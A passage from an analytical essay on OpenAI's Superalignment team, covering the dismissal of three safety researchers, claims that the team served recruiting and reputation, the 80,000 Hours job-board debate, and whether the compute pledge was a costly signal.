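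The researchers gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied that they were the source of the article. They said it had undermined their own efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. Each of them also answered a more specific charge:

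- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked. She had opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
- Balesni said that his work on monitoring required him to talk to outsiders, that senior people supported it, and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them.

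These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could have objected to how the researchers shared information rather than to their views on safety, which would fit Korbak's report of what the company told him. If so, the dispute is about what the rules were. The three researchers wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on, and that they had followed the norms of the time. OpenAI has not said publicly which rules they broke. The researchers' letter did not mention Greenblatt or the Signal chats, although they have said that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

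OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner in a similar dispute in April 2024, a month before it closed the Superalignment team. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Safety researchers often need expert criticism from outside, but a company has legitimate reasons to protect its model designs. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, to keep its promise to place independent auditors inside the company, and to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models.

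On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and gave him until 13 November to explain what the three had shared and why that justified dismissal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that the lawmakers also raised an earlier warning, citing The New York Times. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, this was a specific example of what Leike had complained about in general terms two years earlier.

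## Did the team mainly serve recruiting and reputation?

People who call the Superalignment team a recruiting or publicity exercise may mean that OpenAI set it up to attract staff and goodwill. They may mean only that it had that effect, whatever OpenAI intended. Or they may mean that the people it attracted ended up speeding up capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful. Any of these could be true without the others.

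Each claim also needs its own evidence. The best evidence of OpenAI's motive would be messages or testimony from the people who approved the team. Application figures, or recruits' accounts of why they joined, would show whether the team attracted people. Testing the capabilities claim would require career histories that cover where the hires came from, what they worked on later and what they would otherwise have done.

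Hiring is not evidence of a bad motive, since any new research team has to hire. Leike also said openly that OpenAI chose the 20% figure partly to show that it was serious. The criticism therefore has to be that OpenAI put recruiting and reputation ahead of the research.

### Did it attract people?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was on the team from the start, gave the most direct evidence that the pledge helped with hiring. He told Patel that the compute commitment "was how a lot of people were recruited", but did not say how many. His own reasons for joining were different. He thought the problem was important and solvable, he liked the people, and Sutskever was backing the project. He wanted to join something like Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid vaccines.

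Mowshowitz wrote of this interview in *OpenAI #8* that recruiting people on a "very loud public commitment of resources" and then withholding the resources "seems quite bad". That criticism holds whatever OpenAI's motive was, because the recruits had already made career decisions based on the promise.

The team grew by only about five people before OpenAI closed it, half of what Leike had expected for 2023 alone. Some people left before then, so the team hired more than five, but this was still a small gain for OpenAI. A large recruiting benefit would have to come from people who joined other teams because the company looked responsible. Leike encouraged listeners to apply for any role at OpenAI, but there are no public figures on how many applied because of his team.

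OpenAI had a reason to want the team to help with recruiting and reputation. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that AI start-ups depend unusually heavily on scarce talent. But every AI company has that reason, so it cannot explain why OpenAI set up this particular team.

### The former employees' brief

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including former Superalignment team member William Saunders, asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company. They opposed OpenAI's plan to remove its nonprofit's control of the business, and argued that the nonprofit's control had been important in recruiting them. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* reported their statement that many employees had joined because the nonprofit's mission inspired them. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI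 employees say Sam Altman misled them*, some had turned down Google or Anthropic because they expected the nonprofit to keep development ethical.

Leike did not sign the brief, but he made a similar complaint about the restructuring: "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI." He had himself cited the nonprofit's control when recruiting.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, made the harshest accusation in a three-page declaration. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes his conclusion that OpenAI had used its charter as a smoke screen, "something to attract and retain idealistic talent". In that 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to develop AGI for the benefit of all, put safety research first and avoid a dangerous race. Markov was therefore not describing the Superalignment team, which OpenAI created five years later.

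Markov's reasoning began with the exit agreements. Altman denied knowing about the equity clause, and then documents with his signature came out. Markov concluded that Altman had lied, though a signature does not prove that he had read the clause. Futurism quotes Markov as also inferring that Altman was "very likely lying to employees about a number of other important topics", including the commitment to safe AGI. Those topics could include the compute pledge, but none of these four press accounts quotes Markov on the pledge or the team. He was judging Altman's honesty in general, and he did not report a conversation in which anybody at OpenAI planned to use safety promises as bait.

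Markov worked for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on his allegations about Altman, but said that the nonprofit would remain and its mission would stay the same.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues before her at that stage. She did not rule on whether the employees were right, and the court never tested Markov's statement. Rosie Campbell, who also signed the brief, testified under oath at the 2026 trial.

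### The dispute over OpenAI job listings

80,000 Hours had broadcast Leike's appeal for applicants and also advertised OpenAI vacancies on its job board. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) asked it to stop listing them. The post appeared on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Raemon believed the job board was the movement's largest channel of talent. The post cited the unmet compute promise, the exit agreements, former employees' doubts about OpenAI's safety culture, and former board member Helen Toner's account of how Altman had misled OpenAI's board.

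Raemon worried about safety-washing, or using visible safety work to make a company look more responsible than it is. Raemon expected that if OpenAI announced another team like Superalignment, it would do only "the minimum necessary to look good". Raemon would be reassured only by a sacrifice that a company trying to lure people in would be extremely unlikely to make, such as Altman leaving OpenAI.

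This prediction about what OpenAI would do next does not establish why the company created the original team. Raemon called the compute promise "basically a straightforward lie", but immediately acknowledged that it might not have been one. If OpenAI meant to keep the promise in July 2023 and dropped it later, it broke the promise but did not lie in making it.

Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied that he too had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise work on existential safety. After the news of May 2024, he had cut the listings to information security and direct safety work. But he did not regard a listing as an endorsement. He argued that even a reckless company would want to stop its models from leaking, and that the world was better off if it succeeded. He thought talented people should also take the safety jobs, even if they would lack political power and "play second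 fiddle to capabilities work".

Raemon then asked how Barnes would recognise a fake safety job. One current advertisement was for an alignment researcher who would "push the frontiers of what state-of-the-art language models can accomplish" and who wanted to keep powerful AI under human control. Raemon guessed, with 60% confidence, that the job was closer to capabilities work with some lip service to alignment. Barnes thought OpenAI's descriptions of its safety teams were unlikely to be outright lies. He would count it against a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year or changed its stated goal to focus less on safety.

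The Superalignment team would have passed both of Barnes's tests until it closed. It published its best-known paper within five months and kept its goal throughout, even while OpenAI's leaders refused its requests for chips. Someone using the tests could identify a team that does no safety research, but not one whose employer withholds the resources it needs.

80,000 Hours became more critical of OpenAI but kept advertising some of its jobs. In March 2026 it listed 30 OpenAI vacancies in safety, policy and security on its job board, while warning that it did "not recommend almost any roles" at the company. It kept these listings because OpenAI might build AGI within a decade, which could make safety work there extremely important. In July, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) called the situation with AI "all-hands-on-deck" and announced that the board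 would no longer list mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change.

If AGI is close, Barnes has a stronger case for filling safety jobs wherever companies are building it. But Raemon's worry is also more serious, because researchers who join a team without real support have less time to find that out and go elsewhere. Job seekers still face this choice. In August 2026 the effective altruism *Opportunities Board*, which takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and a similar organisation, advertised an OpenAI job that included scalable oversight, one of the Superalignment team's main methods.

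### Was the pledge too expensive to be a pose?

The best-known argument that OpenAI was sincere came from Scott Alexander in the month of the announcement. In *Links For July 2023* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that the team was strong evidence, at least for him, that OpenAI really cared about alignment, because the company was committing "more resources than would be worth spending on a posture". He also mentioned that the team was hiring. His reaction is evidence that the announcement won OpenAI goodwill.

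Alexander was treating the pledge as a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because it would not be worthwhile for an insincere actor. Suppose that looking responsible is worth $50 million to a company, and that a research programme costs $100 million. A company that wants only the reputation would lose $50 million by running the programme. A company that also values the research itself at $80 million would come out $30 million ahead. Observers can therefore infer that a company running the programme cares about the research.

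The inference fails if the company can get the reputation before it pays. Suppose it promises the full $100 million but spends only $10 million. A company that wants only the reputation would then gain $40 million, so the promise no longer distinguishes it from a sincere company. The threat of being caught could fix this, but only if breaking the promise would cost the company more than $40 million. OpenAI was in this position in July 2023. It had announced the compute but not yet provided it, and the pledge's vague wording made a breach hard to prove.

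OpenAI did give the team some of its chief scientist's time and pay its members' salaries. At the rates it advertised for research engineers, 25 people would have cost between $6 million and $11 million a year, plus equity. That was a small expense for a company that investors valued at $300 billion by 2025. Alexander's argument depended on the promised compute, and according to Kahn's sources, OpenAI did not provide most of it.

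The shortfall takes away most of Alexander's reason for believing OpenAI, but it is only moderate evidence that the company was insincere in 2023. An insincere company would probably have withheld the compute, but a sincere one might also have done so after a change of leadership or priorities. Aschenbrenner's account fits a change of mind, since he linked the shortfall to the board crisis of November 2023, after which there was "some reprioritization". The charge of insincerity gets more support from the one source who told Kahn that the trouble with compute began at the start.

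The team's published research is better evidence that its members were sincere. They worked on the problem they had advertised and produced results that outsiders could check and use. The research is weaker evidence about the motives of the executives who controlled the compute, since a company could let researchers do honest work and still value the team mainly for its effect on the company's reputation.

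If OpenAI wanted the team mainly to improve its reputation, the plan went badly. After Leike resigned, The Information remarked that Altman would not have wanted such statements made public and that government officials were sure to raise the matter with him. Five senators did so two months later. A company concerned mainly with appearances had good reason to give the team enough chips to keep its leaders quiet. But OpenAI may have misjudged the risk, particularly since its exit agreements discouraged people from criticising it after they left. The damage is therefore stronger evidence against a careful publicity plan than against a careless one.

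### Did the team speed up capabilities research?

In a 2023 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked Leike what he would say to people who hesitated to apply because they might help make AI more powerful. Leike replied that they should not apply to the capabilities team. He argued that so many people already worked on capabilities that "one more or less won't make it go that much faster", whereas one more person could make a much larger difference in alignment, a much smaller field. He even thought it could be worth taking an ordinary machine learning job to build skills and switching to alignment later.

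Whether he was right about headcount depends on how many extra people the team drew in, what share of them moved to capabilities work, and the sizes of the two fields.

growth of alignment = extra hires × share who stay ÷ alignment researchers

growth of capabilities = extra hires × share who move ÷ capabilities researchers

All the numbers in this example and the table are invented. Suppose there are 500 alignment researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, and the team draws in 40 people from outside AI. If a quarter of them move to capabilities work, alignment gains 30 people, or 6%, and capabilities gains 10, or 0.1%. With fields of these sizes, alignment grows by a larger percentage than capabilities unless more than 95% of the hires move. The table changes one assumption at a time.

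| Case | Alignment | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hires from outside AI, a quarter of whom move | +6% | +0.1% |
| Three quarters move | +2% | +0.3% |
| The hires would otherwise have worked on alignment elsewhere | −2% | +0.1% |
| The hires would otherwise have worked on capabilities elsewhere | +6% | −0.3% |
| Capabilities means one leading company's 250 researchers | +6% | +4% |

Leike's argument holds even if many people transfer, but it fails if the team mostly took people from other alignment groups. It also looks much weaker if a few leading companies set the pace of AI, because ten more people would be a sizeable addition to one of them. The argument also depends on 1% more alignment research being worth at least as much as 1% more capabilities research, which nobody has measured.

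The real numbers are mostly unknown because no public list shows where the team's members came from. Leike wanted to hire machine learning engineers with no background in alignment, who would fit the first or fourth case. Aschenbrenner fits neither very well. He had done economics research and then worked at the Future Fund, a foundation that already gave money to reduce risks from AI, so he might have worked on AI safety anyway.

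Their later careers are almost as hard to trace. Nobody has published how many of the members OpenAI reassigned took up capabilities work. Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that the company also gave the members of its Mission Alignment team other roles. Leike stayed in alignment research when he moved to Anthropic, although that company also builds some of the most capable models.

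Alignment work may speed up capabilities more through the research itself than through added headcount. Leike would not promise Wiblin that his team's work would avoid speeding up capabilities, and said that some of the biggest successes in alignment would do so. RLHF was the obvious example. It made models so much more useful that critics regarded it as an advance in capabilities. Leike answered that it mostly brought out skills the model already had. For GPT-3, RLHF took less than 2% of the compute used in the original training.

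That is a good technical answer, but it doesn't remove the concern. A method that makes a model more useful also makes it easier to sell, and the revenue can pay for stronger models. Leike himself counted the "commercial impact" of RLHF as a benefit, because it showed that alignment was worth investing in. The Superalignment team's critic models could have a similar effect, since a model that finds bugs is useful to any company that sells a coding assistant.

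One listener asked why the team wouldn't avoid commercially useful work, since companies would pay for it anyway. Leike said his goal was to solve the problem, and if some of the work turned out to be commercially useful, "great". He expected that some of it would not be. He did not really address whether other people would have done the profitable part without his team. If so, the team added little to capabilities by doing it, but it also used scarce alignment researchers on work that did not need them.

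By 2026, 80,000 Hours was giving more cautious advice than Leike had. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* describes such a job as an important option for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks, but says the impact is hard to assess and the work may do substantial harm. Its *What should you do next?* addresses OpenAI's staff directly and urges them to use their expertise and influence while they have them. It credits current employees with winning "meaningful clarifications and commitments" from OpenAI about its political activities. Its other two examples, Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, left the company. Leung is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project.
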